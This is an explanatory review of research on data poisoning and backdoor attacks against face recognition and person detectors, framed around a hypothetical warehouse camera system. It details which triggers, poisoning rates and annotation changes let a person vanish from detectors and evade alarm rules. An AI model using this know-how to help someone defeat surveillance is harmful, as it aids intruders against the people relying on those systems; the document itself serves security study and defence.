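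Fine-tuning all the layers therefore made this attack harder but made the group attack on faces more damaging. The clean-label attack relies on the fish and the altered dog keeping similar features, and training the earlier layers can make those features less similar. In the group attack, every mislabelled image belongs to the group, so the false labels can do more harm if the earlier layers learn to recognise the group better.

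### When clean-label attacks fail

Many of the early success rates depended on how the researchers had trained the victim's model. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested several attacks under the same conditions. The method from *Poison Frogs!* succeeded in 92% of trials in a setup close to the original. Its success rate fell to 51% when they used a more common training algorithm and simple data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images).

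An attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) did even worse, falling from 88% to 19%. It surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, and is designed to work on networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that many attacks were much weaker against ResNet-18, a widely used network, than against the less common ones in the original tests. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable. Every attack became less effective when the researchers allowed only small changes to each pixel.

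Training a model from scratch used to hinder these attacks more than it does now. *MetaPoison* (2020) used an approximate solution to the two-level problem and reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that started from random parameters. Xu and colleagues tested a later method, gradient matching, on networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the false label.

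In one experiment, researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and tried to make the model misclassify 100 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but success varied widely across the 900 combinations of picture and target class. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would be easier to attack without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. Among images of planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 that the models classified correctly most often and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often. Some of this gap may exist because a clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted, which happened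 in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and false answer across all ten classes. The prediction failed on a dataset with only 500 images per class, so a company with little data could not rely on it.

In all these trials, the attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and the training method. Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that success drops severely when the attacker has to work with a substitute model.

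Camera systems are also harder to attack this way because the attacker has to choose the target image in advance. That is plausible for a stored passport photo but not for a person walking through a yard, where every frame is different. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching with 500 poisoned images to target 30 known images at once. On average, the model misclassified 7.2% of the targets when they were random pictures from one class, and 13.4% when they came from a single group with similar features. The rate for one such group was 95.1%, so some groups are far more vulnerable than others. But the attacker already had all the target images, and the experiment did not test new pictures from the same group.

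## How does a model learn to respond to a hidden trigger?

The clean-label attacks described so far work on images that the attacker has chosen in advance. A backdoor also works on new images that contain the trigger, such as the yellow umbrella at the warehouse.

### Two losses that can both be low

The attacker's false label appears almost everywhere the trigger does, so during training the trigger becomes a reliable way to predict that label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training loss as two sums:

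L(θ) = [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ] + [ ℓ(f(x′₁; θ), a) + … + ℓ(f(x′ₘ; θ), a) ]

The first bracket is the clean loss, which covers the n untouched examples and their true labels. The second is the attack loss, which covers the m examples that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label a.

Suppose 180 of the warehouse's 18,000 training frames show a person with the umbrella, and the attacker has deleted the boxes in all 180. A model that ignored the umbrella would have to give every figure the same probability of being a person, and the best value would be 17,820/18,000, or 0.99. The table again uses log loss to compare this model with one that uses the umbrella.

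| | Probability without umbrella | Probability with umbrella | Average clean loss | Average attack loss | Average over all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the umbrella | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| Model uses the umbrella | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Using the umbrella cuts the average loss by more than four-fifths and leaves the clean loss unchanged. With the umbrella, the model doesn't need the kind of compromise it had to make at Gate 7. If the dataset also held 180 frames of people with equally yellow umbrellas and intact boxes, the best probability for an umbrella carrier would be 0.5. A trigger that rarely occurs by chance therefore works better for the attacker.

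Gu and colleagues compare a backdoor to a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network's output. An attacker usually can't add a network, but training can produce the same behaviour within the existing one. They found groups of neurons in their street-sign model that were active only when the trigger was present.

The way training adjusts neurons helps explain why ordinary images don't correct the fault. A common type of neuron computes max(0, w·z + b), where z is its input and w and b are parameters that training adjusts. When w·z + b is below zero, the output is zero and small changes to w or b leave it at zero, so the gradient for those parameters is also zero. If a neuron responds only to the umbrella, frames without it don't change the neuron's parameters, however many the firm adds.

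### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the other as a probability:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = a, given that y ≠ a ]

T(x) is the test image x with the trigger added, and y is the true label of x. The condition excludes images whose true label is a. Wenger and colleagues do not state this condition, and their untampered face recognition models score about 10%, presumably because one in ten of the people in the test is the target.

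An attacker needs both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. If clean accuracy drops, the company may reject the model before anyone can use the backdoor, and if the attack success rate is low, the attacker can't rely on it. For the warehouse's detector, the attack success rate would be the share of umbrella carriers it misses. The untampered detector already misses 5% of people, so a rate of 5% would not count as success.

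### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in all the original images. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and false answer. The untampered network misread 0.5% of clean digits, and the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. With the trigger present, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images.

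Researchers superimposed a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, on the street signs in training photographs.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (untampered network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages don't show this drop, but a company could notice it by checking each class separately. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this test covered only one sign.

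The attacker in those experiments controlled the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much weaker attacker, such as an insider who can add a few images but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The goal was to make a face recognition system, of the kind that opens doors for employees, mistake the attacker for a particular person. The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

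The simplest attack used one photograph of a face. The researchers added five copies of it with slight random noise to the training data, all labeled with another person's name. In ten repetitions with different faces, the system always gave the false name to the original photograph and to new noisy copies of it.

The researchers used glasses as the trigger so that anyone could activate the backdoor. After training on 57 images with purple sunglasses pasted on, the system assigned the target's identity to about 90% of faces with the same sunglasses. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. Other glasses never activated the backdoor, so a visitor who happened to wear sunglasses would be unlikely to reveal it.

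The 57 images were less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it had only about 470 images, so 57 more would be roughly a tenth of the pictures under that person's name.

Less conspicuous triggers sometimes require more poisoned images. Purple sunglasses blended in at 20% opacity, which people find hard to see, still required only 57. Black-framed reading glasses at the same opacity required about ten times as many, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

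These were digital edits, so the researchers also photographed five friends in real glasses. For each test, they left one friend out of the training data and used photographs of the other four and edited images. With 40 poisoned examples, the real sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, the sunglasses still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned examples. Reading glasses were a less reliable trigger.

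The attack worked even when the researchers started with a network already trained on a large set of clean faces and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The purple sunglasses triggered it 86.3% of the time with 115 poisoned images and 93.13% of the time with 230.

### Everyday objects on real faces

An experiment with five friends is too small to show which objects make good triggers. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects that anyone can buy. They fine-tuned the last two layers of three face recognition networks on training images, a quarter of which were poisoned. The table shows results for two of the networks.

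| Object | VGG16: clean accuracy | VGG16: attack success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | DenseNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 98% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 94% | 81% |
| Bandana | 100% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
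| Clip-on earrings | 92% | 69% | 63% | 85% |

Attack success alone is not enough to judge a trigger. On DenseNet, earrings had a higher attack success rate than white tape, but the model trained with earrings also misidentified more than a third of ordinary faces, so a company would be unlikely to install it.

The earrings' position explains their failure better than their size does, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. The researchers mapped which parts of the image affected the networks' answers and found that the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face, while earrings hang at the edge. When the team digitally moved the earrings onto the face, attack success on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face reduced it from 99% to 81%. A trigger therefore works better in a part of the image the model already uses to tell its classes apart. A person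 detector relies on other parts of the image, so these results don't show which clothes or objects would work as triggers for one.

The attacker had to poison 15–25% of the training data, a far larger share than Chen and colleagues used, although the dataset was also far smaller. In a variant that resembles a dishonest contractor's position, the attacker supplied images of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of those images. Sunglasses still worked as a trigger every time, dot stickers 85% of the time and white tape 68%.

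The attacker may not need to photograph anyone for the training data. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto ordinary portraits, trained models on the edited images, and found that real sunglasses and bandanas set off the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. Blurring the test photographs or adding noise left the attack's success rate high for both objects, even when it noticeably reduced accuracy on photographs without the trigger.

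*FIGhost* (2025), which attacks traffic-sign recognition with fluorescent ink, points out that an ordinary physical trigger affects every target once it is in place, and that someone has to go back to remove it. Glasses used as a trigger avoid both problems because the wearer can take them off.

Recent work has moved to less obvious triggers and to other parts of face recognition systems. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attack that uses subtle make-up. The attacker's photographs with make-up go into the training set under the name of the person they want to impersonate. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) try to find triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat in a finished network. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) targets the check, made before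 recognition, of whether the face in front of the camera is live or a fake such as a photograph. Once poisoned, the check can accept one particular kind of fake as live.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) questions whether such attacks are practical, because outsiders often know nothing about the system and cannot change its training data. This objection is good when a company buys a finished product, but weaker when the company trains on faces that its own staff collect and label, because Chen and colleagues considered attacks by an insider.

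### Backdoors with correct labels

All the backdoors above rely on false labels, which a reviewer can notice. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each label fit its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

They then tried adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, but this mostly failed. Even when they altered a quarter of the images in a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird by its shape, so a pattern in the corner adds little. At the warehouse, this would be like leaving the yellow umbrella in an empty yard. The frames would be correctly labelled as empty, but the detector could already recognise an empty yard without the umbrella.

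Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to shift a picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, changed the pixels in the direction that most increased a separate classifier's loss:

choose x′ to maximise ℓ(f(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the change, so people still see a bird and agree with the label y. The change makes the bird's usual features less useful, so the model relies more on the trigger during training. The researchers confirmed this by removing the trigger from the poisoned images during training, which raised the loss on those images from low to high.

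Poisoning with correct labels, called a clean-label attack, takes more effort and is less reliable than poisoning with false labels. With false labels, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a very effective attack. With altered pixels and correct labels, the same number gave more than 50% success on only half of the classes. The clean-label attacker also needs a separate trained model and similar images. A fainter trigger failed with 75 images and needed about 300. Random flipping and cropping during training made a pattern in one corner almost useless, but a pattern copied to all four corners worked even better with them than without. *NT-ML* (2025) also finds that clean-label backdoors are stealthier but succeed less often.

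Attackers can poison a model with less effort by choosing carefully which images to alter. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that most attacks choose these images at random, and proposes selecting them together with the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers a company that uses a generative model to produce extra training images from a small collection. An attacker can add a faint trigger to the generated images of one class without changing the original images or any labels.

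### Does fine-tuning remove an inherited backdoor?

A backdoor in a downloaded base model can still reduce accuracy after a firm fine-tunes the model on clean frames. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network that started from an untampered model, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% loss of accuracy reported earlier came from a stronger version of the backdoor, made by multiplying the input weights of the backdoor neurons by 20. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

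In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested fine-tuning on three backdoored networks, both alone and after removing the neurons that were least active on clean inputs.

| Network | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After removing neurons and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

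Fine-tuning did not reduce clean accuracy on any of the networks, so clean accuracy could not show which backdoors remained. The traffic-sign attack could also survive fine-tuning more easily, because any wrong answer counted as a success. Liu and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's failure to remove some backdoors to neurons that stay inactive on clean data, because fine-tuning does not change their weights. This can't be the whole explanation, since the face network had such neurons too and fine-tuning removed its backdoor completely.

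A model may lose a backdoor more easily when the dataset has few images per class. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a *BadNets*-style attack on face recognition from 83% to 3%. The paper suggests that the network lost the backdoor easily because the dataset had only 14 images of each person.

Other backdoors are harder to remove than those in *BadNets*. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned models with four kinds of backdoor on all the clean examples available. Attack success stayed high for most of them, but not for *BadNets*. A backdoored model already has a low loss on clean images, so training on them changes its parameters very little. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, cites measurements in which the size of the weights hardly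 changed during fine-tuning.

A backdoor from fewer poisoned examples can be harder to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that retraining only the last layer removed the backdoor when 10% of the original training data was poisoned, but not when 1% was. The model's internal features for triggered and clean images were clearly separate at 10% but overlapped at 1%, where the earlier layers had to change as well.

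This may partly reconcile these failures with *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which claims that carefully designed fine-tuning is enough. Ordinary fine-tuning is meant to keep what the base model has learned, whereas several of the more successful methods are designed to move the parameters away from their starting values. Their success also depends on the clean data used. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares images from the original source with synthetic images and images from elsewhere, and proposes adapting the data to the model before use.

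A low attack success rate after cleaning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that traces can remain in the model's features, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor just by sending queries to the cleaned model.

A more drastic option is distillation, in which a company trains a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean data. An artificial trigger never appears in that data, so the new model usually doesn't learn the backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can survive distillation. The attacker finds patterns that already occur in many ordinary images and changes only the labels of images that have them. Because the clean data contains the same patterns, the old model's answers can pass the backdoor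 on to the new one. Attack success stayed above 96% after distillation, though the tests used general image classification rather than person detection.

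## What can poisoning do to a system that analyses camera images?

Most of the backdoors described so far were in classifiers. In a camera monitoring system, several later steps use the detector's output, so poisoned training data can cause errors even in steps that do not learn from data.

### From frame to alarm

At the invented warehouse, each camera sends 25 frames a second to the detector, which returns a list of boxes for every frame. A tracker compares the boxes in successive frames and links those that probably belong to the same person, usually because they overlap or look alike. The linked boxes form a track, which is one person's path through the scene. A counter adds one whenever a track crosses a line such as a doorway, and an alarm rule determines which tracks should alert a guard.

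A single missed frame rarely matters, because the tracker keeps the track open for a short time and continues it when a box reappears nearby. If the misses last longer, the tracker closes the track and later opens a new one, so the system treats one person as two. An alarm for anyone who stays in the yard for more than a minute would then restart its timer. If the misses happen as the person walks through the doorway, the counter does not count them.

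When the detector misses someone in every frame, the system creates no track for them, and the later steps behave as if that person were not there. The error may still show up in the counts. Suppose 12 people enter the warehouse, but the system counts 11 because one of them is wearing a trigger that makes the detector miss them. If that person is still wearing the trigger when everyone leaves, the system counts 11 people out and the totals match. If they take it off before leaving, the system counts 12 out, and someone could investigate the difference.

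Researchers usually report the share of frames or objects on which a disappearance attack works, which differs from the chance of getting past an alarm. An intruder who takes ten seconds to cross the yard appears in 250 frames. The table gives the chance that the alarm sounds under two hypothetical rules, assuming for simplicity that each frame is an independent trial.

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the intruder | Alarm after one detection | Alarm after five detections in a row |
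|---|---|---|
| 5% (untampered) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 98% | 99% | under 0.001% |

Under the first rule, even a backdoor that works in 98% of frames would almost certainly fail. But a guard would also have to go out for every one-frame false alarm, so a firm has good reason to wait for several detections, which makes a backdoor much more useful to an attacker. In real footage, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so misses and detections come in long runs instead of independently. This would lower the 99% in the first column and raise the smallest figures in the second.

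### Why hiding a person is harder than renaming one

Making an object disappear is harder for a backdoor than making a detector misname it. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives as the main reason that a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. A later step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best box in each cluster and discards the rest. A backdoor in a classifier has to change only one answer, but a backdoor that hides a person from a detector has to lower the score of every box that fits them, because the detector still reports the person if one such box survives.

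Leaving out an annotation affects all these boxes at once. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, show how this works in YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes with a confidence score C. One part of the loss covers every proposed box that does not match an annotated object:

L = λ × [ (C₁ − 0)² + (C₂ − 0)² + … ]

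Here λ is a fixed weight, and the zeros are the confidence that training aims for. The proposed box that matches a person has a target close to 1 if an annotator marked that person, and 0 if not. If the model gives an unmarked person's box a confidence of 0.9, this adds λ × 0.81 to the loss, and training lowers the confidence. The formula doesn't distinguish regions that nobody has checked from background, so an unmarked person counts as background.

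Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a region as background when it scores low for every class. Hiding an object from a detector is therefore equivalent to making the detector misclassify it as background.

Attackers can also exploit the large number of candidate boxes to slow the system down. In the worst case, non-maximum suppression compares every box with every other box, so doubling the boxes quadruples the comparisons. Baek, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Event Burst Trigger*, added a trigger and clusters of false, overlapping boxes to about 10% of the training frames. When the trigger appeared later, the detector proposed so many boxes that non-maximum suppression took up to 38 times as long, although most of the boxes were then discarded. They tested the attack on driving data from event cameras,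 which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. An ordinary security camera system might slow down much less, but if it fell behind, it would have to skip frames or raise alarms late.

### A shop-bought T-shirt

Ma and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear for about $3.50 to use as a trigger. They filmed three volunteers wearing this shirt or the same design in black or yellow, and split the videos into frames. Then they drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. Because people in the black and yellow shirts had boxes, the detector had to learn the combination of the bear and the colour, not just the bear.

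This gave them 502 poisoned images, which they added to 14,041 ordinary ones from Pascal VOC, a standard research collection. They later added 50 more poisoned images, taken in worse light and at greater distances, bringing the total to 552, or 3.8% of the training images. They used this data to fine-tune three one-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass, and did not change the training procedure.

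The tests used 19 videos filmed with a phone, about 11,800 frames in all. The people who wore the blue shirt in these videos did not appear in the training images. The attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector returned no box that overlapped the wearer by at least half, the usual threshold. The table shows the average success rate in each setting.

| Setting | Videos | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
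|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small indoor rooms | 3 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera circling the wearer | 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground outdoors | 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Entrance of an underground car park | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court with more than ten people | 3 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Crowded indoor space | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

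The detectors still found other people. YOLOv3's average precision for the class "person" was 89.2 without the poisoned images and 88.7 with them. Average precision combines missed detections and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. YOLOv4 and CenterNet scored slightly higher with the poisoned images. The detectors also found people in red and grey versions of the bear shirt, colours that were not in the training data. When five students took turns wearing the blue shirt, the detectors missed whichever student had it on.

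Light and distance had the largest effect, because they determine how clearly the camera records the bear. Before the team added the 50 extra images, the attack on YOLOv3 worked in 85.9% of frames on average. It worked in 58.2% of frames in one video from the basketball court, where people were up to ten metres away. With the extra images, these figures rose to 97.9% and 100%. The team measured the improvement on the same videos, so the final rates may partly reflect images chosen to correct earlier failures. The longest distance in any test was ten metres, and a camera overlooking a warehouse yard may have to cover several times that.

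The nineteenth video, which the table leaves out, showed people walking down the car park ramp with their backs to the camera. The bear was out of sight, and the detectors found the wearer. Ma and colleagues do not count this as a failed attack because the trigger was not visible. In two other videos, the wearer turned around, and the detectors found them while the bear was hidden. Some of the success rates for those videos are still 100%, so the averages apparently leave out such frames. In a yard with cameras on opposite sides, one camera would usually film the wearer's back, and a shirt printed only on the front would not hide them from that camera.

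Earlier researchers had tried to hide people from untampered detectors with printed patterns, which is a form of evasion attack. Ma and colleagues list success rates between 17% and 64% for three such patterns on an older version of YOLO, but the test videos were different, so the comparison is rough. More importantly for a company, an evasion pattern has to suit a particular detector and may look odd, whereas someone who can poison the training data can choose an ordinary garment.

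### What the T-shirt experiment did not show

The same poisoned data mostly failed on a fourth detector, Faster R-CNN. The attack's success rate averaged 14.3% and was below 6% in 12 of the 16 videos that counted. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first selects areas that might contain an object, and a second part of the model then classifies them. For each image, the proposal network trains on a sample of about 256 regions, with the background regions chosen at random. The unmarked wearer counts as background, but an image has so many other background regions that the sample seldom includes the wearer.

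Ma and colleagues raised the average success rate to 94% by changing the training procedure. They forced the region containing the wearer into the sample as background. They also added a loss term that made the model's features for the picture resemble those for a copy with a grey block over the wearer. Someone who can only edit images and labels, such as an annotator, could not make either change.

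The attacker in the experiment also differed from the insider at the warehouse. In the main scenario, a company hands its data to an outside supplier, which trains the model and returns it with a backdoor. For the one-stage detectors, the supplier only poisoned the data, so an employee who can add images and leave out boxes could in principle do the same. But the researchers ran the training themselves and knew its settings. An insider might face a different detector, stronger data augmentation or a second annotator who draws the missing boxes.

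They also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user downloads the poisoned CenterNet and retrains it on clean images of the original 20 classes plus two new ones, elephants and stop signs. Retraining lowered the backdoor's average success rate from 98.95% to 78.54%. The backdoor still worked in every frame of four videos, all filmed within two metres, but its success rate dropped to 52.6% in one outdoor video. In the simplified alarm table, a detector that misses someone in 80% of frames almost always fails to trigger an alarm that requires five detections in a row, so retraining would not necessarily make this backdoor harmless.

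### Four ways to change a detector's output

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines four attacks on detectors, including disappearance. The researchers pasted a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern into training images and changed the annotations to suit each attack. The table shows the range of results for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on two image collections. The last column shows the results after they fine-tuned the models on clean images from another collection.

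| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | The detector reports a person where there is none | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Regional misclassification | The object with the trigger becomes a "person" | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Global misclassification | Every object in the image becomes a "person" | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
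| Object disappearance | The detector misses the person with the trigger | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

The false person was the easiest effect to produce, because the model only has to recognise the chessboard, whatever else is in the picture. To hide someone, it has to let the chessboard outweigh all the visible evidence of a person. At the warehouse, an attacker could use object generation to make the detector report a sticker on a wall as an intruder all night. The guards might then switch off that camera's alarms.

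The misclassification attacks largely failed after fine-tuning, which Chan and colleagues attribute to differences between the image collections. For example, one counts laptops and computer monitors as televisions and the other does not. The trigger had overridden the features the model had learned for televisions, and fine-tuning replaced those features with different ones. Generation attacks do not depend on the features of a real object, and people look much the same in both collections.

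Changing an object's class may achieve less than the table suggests, because a detector can return two boxes for the same object, one with the false class and one with the true class. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the regional attack on three detectors, more than 99% of the objects with a trigger received the attacker's class, but the detectors also reported the true class for 45–76% of them. If an attacker tried to have a person labelled as a pallet in this way, the list would often still contain the person, and the alarm would sound.

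The disappearance results for Faster R-CNN conflict with those from the T-shirt experiment. Chan and colleagues achieved success rates of 67% and 80% on this detector with data poisoning alone, against 14% for the T-shirt. They poisoned 20% of the images, about five times the share that Ma and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference. When they tried to make sheep disappear in a further test, they could poison only 1% of the images because few contain sheep, and the success rate fell to 37%.

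*ODPure* (2026), which proposes a way to remove backdoors from detectors, still uses the same categories of misclassification, disappearance and generation attacks. *DETOUR* (2026) mentions an attack called AnywhereDoor, which lets an attacker choose between such effects with a single trigger placed anywhere in the image.

### Hiding any object, with or without a missing box

Chan and colleagues removed the boxes from one class. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to hide objects of every kind in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*. They pasted a white patch on randomly chosen objects in 5% of the training images and shrank the boxes of these objects to zero width and height. They argue that the missing boxes look like ordinary mistakes, because annotators commonly overlook objects in crowded pictures.

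With a patch on every object in the test images, the average precision of the poisoned Faster R-CNN fell from 57.5 to 20.1. An untampered model fell only from 58.1 to 55.3, so the patch covering part of each object explains little of the drop. Two other detectors gave similar results. But average precision also falls when a detector draws a box badly or reports an object twice, and Dunnett and colleagues found that this attack often produced duplicate and stray boxes. They found that only 29% of objects actually disappeared on FCOS and 44% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 98% on DINO, a more recent detector. The first paper therefore probably overstated how well the attack hides objects, at least on FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

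Cheng and colleagues hid objects from a detector without changing any annotations. They pasted five small patches of random noise into the background of each poisoned training image, well away from every bounding box, and the detector learned to associate the noise with background. When they put the same patch in the middle of an object at test time, the detector treated that area as background too.

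| Detector | Training images with patches | Objects that disappeared | Same test on an untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

The tests included only objects that the detector found without the patch and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. The success rate therefore excludes objects that the model would have missed anyway. The attacker had to alter every training image for Faster R-CNN and for DETR, a detector based on the transformer design also used in language models. That would be difficult for a contractor but possible for an engineer who can run a script on the stored files.

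A clean-label attack of this kind could give more power to someone who controls only what appears in front of the camera. If a cleaner hung posters with a distinctive pattern around the yard while the firm was collecting footage, annotators could label every frame correctly and the detector might still learn that the pattern belongs to the background. The attack would succeed if the detector then missed a person with the same pattern on their coat. Cheng and colleagues added their patches digitally, so their results do not show that posters would work. If a poster always hung in the same place, the model could also associate the pattern only with that wall.

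The size of the pattern also matters. Dunnett and colleagues repeated this attack with patches that grew and shrank with the object, as a print on clothing does when the wearer moves towards or away from a camera. The attack made only 32–38% of the objects disappear on three detectors. When the training images contained patches of many sizes, the share rose to 55–80%.

### Newer detectors and real triggers

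Many of these experiments are several years old and used software that companies have since replaced. The newest detectors they tested are DINO (2022) and YOLOv8 (2023). Li, Liu and colleagues also attacked YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024). They trained on images with an almost invisible trigger, then activated the backdoor with a different, visible one. They report that average precision fell by 70% or more. If this works outside the laboratory, a reviewer who knew what the attacker was wearing would still not find that visible trigger in the training images.

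Pasted triggers are a more serious limitation than the age of the software. Chan, Cheng and their colleagues measured success with patterns pasted into image files, where the trigger is always sharp, evenly lit and in the expected position. Luo and colleagues printed their patch and stuck it on a pair of scissors and a phone, but they showed only a few photographs and gave no success rate. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in detectors as an early-stage field and the T-shirt as the first physical trigger for a detector.

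Dunnett and colleagues compared pasted and real triggers on traffic signs. They pasted a small blue square on signs in the training images, removed the boxes around those signs and trained four detectors. They then tested the detectors on new images with pasted squares and on pictures of real signs with a physical blue square.

| Detector | Signs that disappeared with a pasted square | Signs that disappeared with a real square |
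|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% |

These figures are for squares in a fixed position. When the position varied, the rate for pasted squares on YOLOv5 dropped to 17.3%. Poisoning more of the data brought little extra success and severely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector.

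Their own attack adds a penalty to the loss function whenever the model is confident about the true class of an object with the trigger. With this penalty, 60–85% of the signs with a real square disappeared, but the attacker has to control the training code. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) assumes the same control and reports disappearance rates of 98–99.9% for barely visible digital triggers. These rates indicate the risk from a malicious supplier or a downloaded base model, but are of little use for estimating what a dishonest annotator could achieve.

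The traffic-sign results are consistent with the T-shirt experiment. The blue square was at most 24 pixels wide, while a shirt covers most of a person's upper body. Ma and colleagues also trained their model with film of the real shirt, so it had seen the shirt creased, shaded and at different angles. In the face recognition experiments, models trained on images with sunglasses pasted in also responded to real sunglasses, perhaps because sunglasses are large. A large, distinctive garment is therefore probably a better trigger than a small sticker, and an attacker who can get it filmed by the company's own cameras doesn't have to paste it into images.

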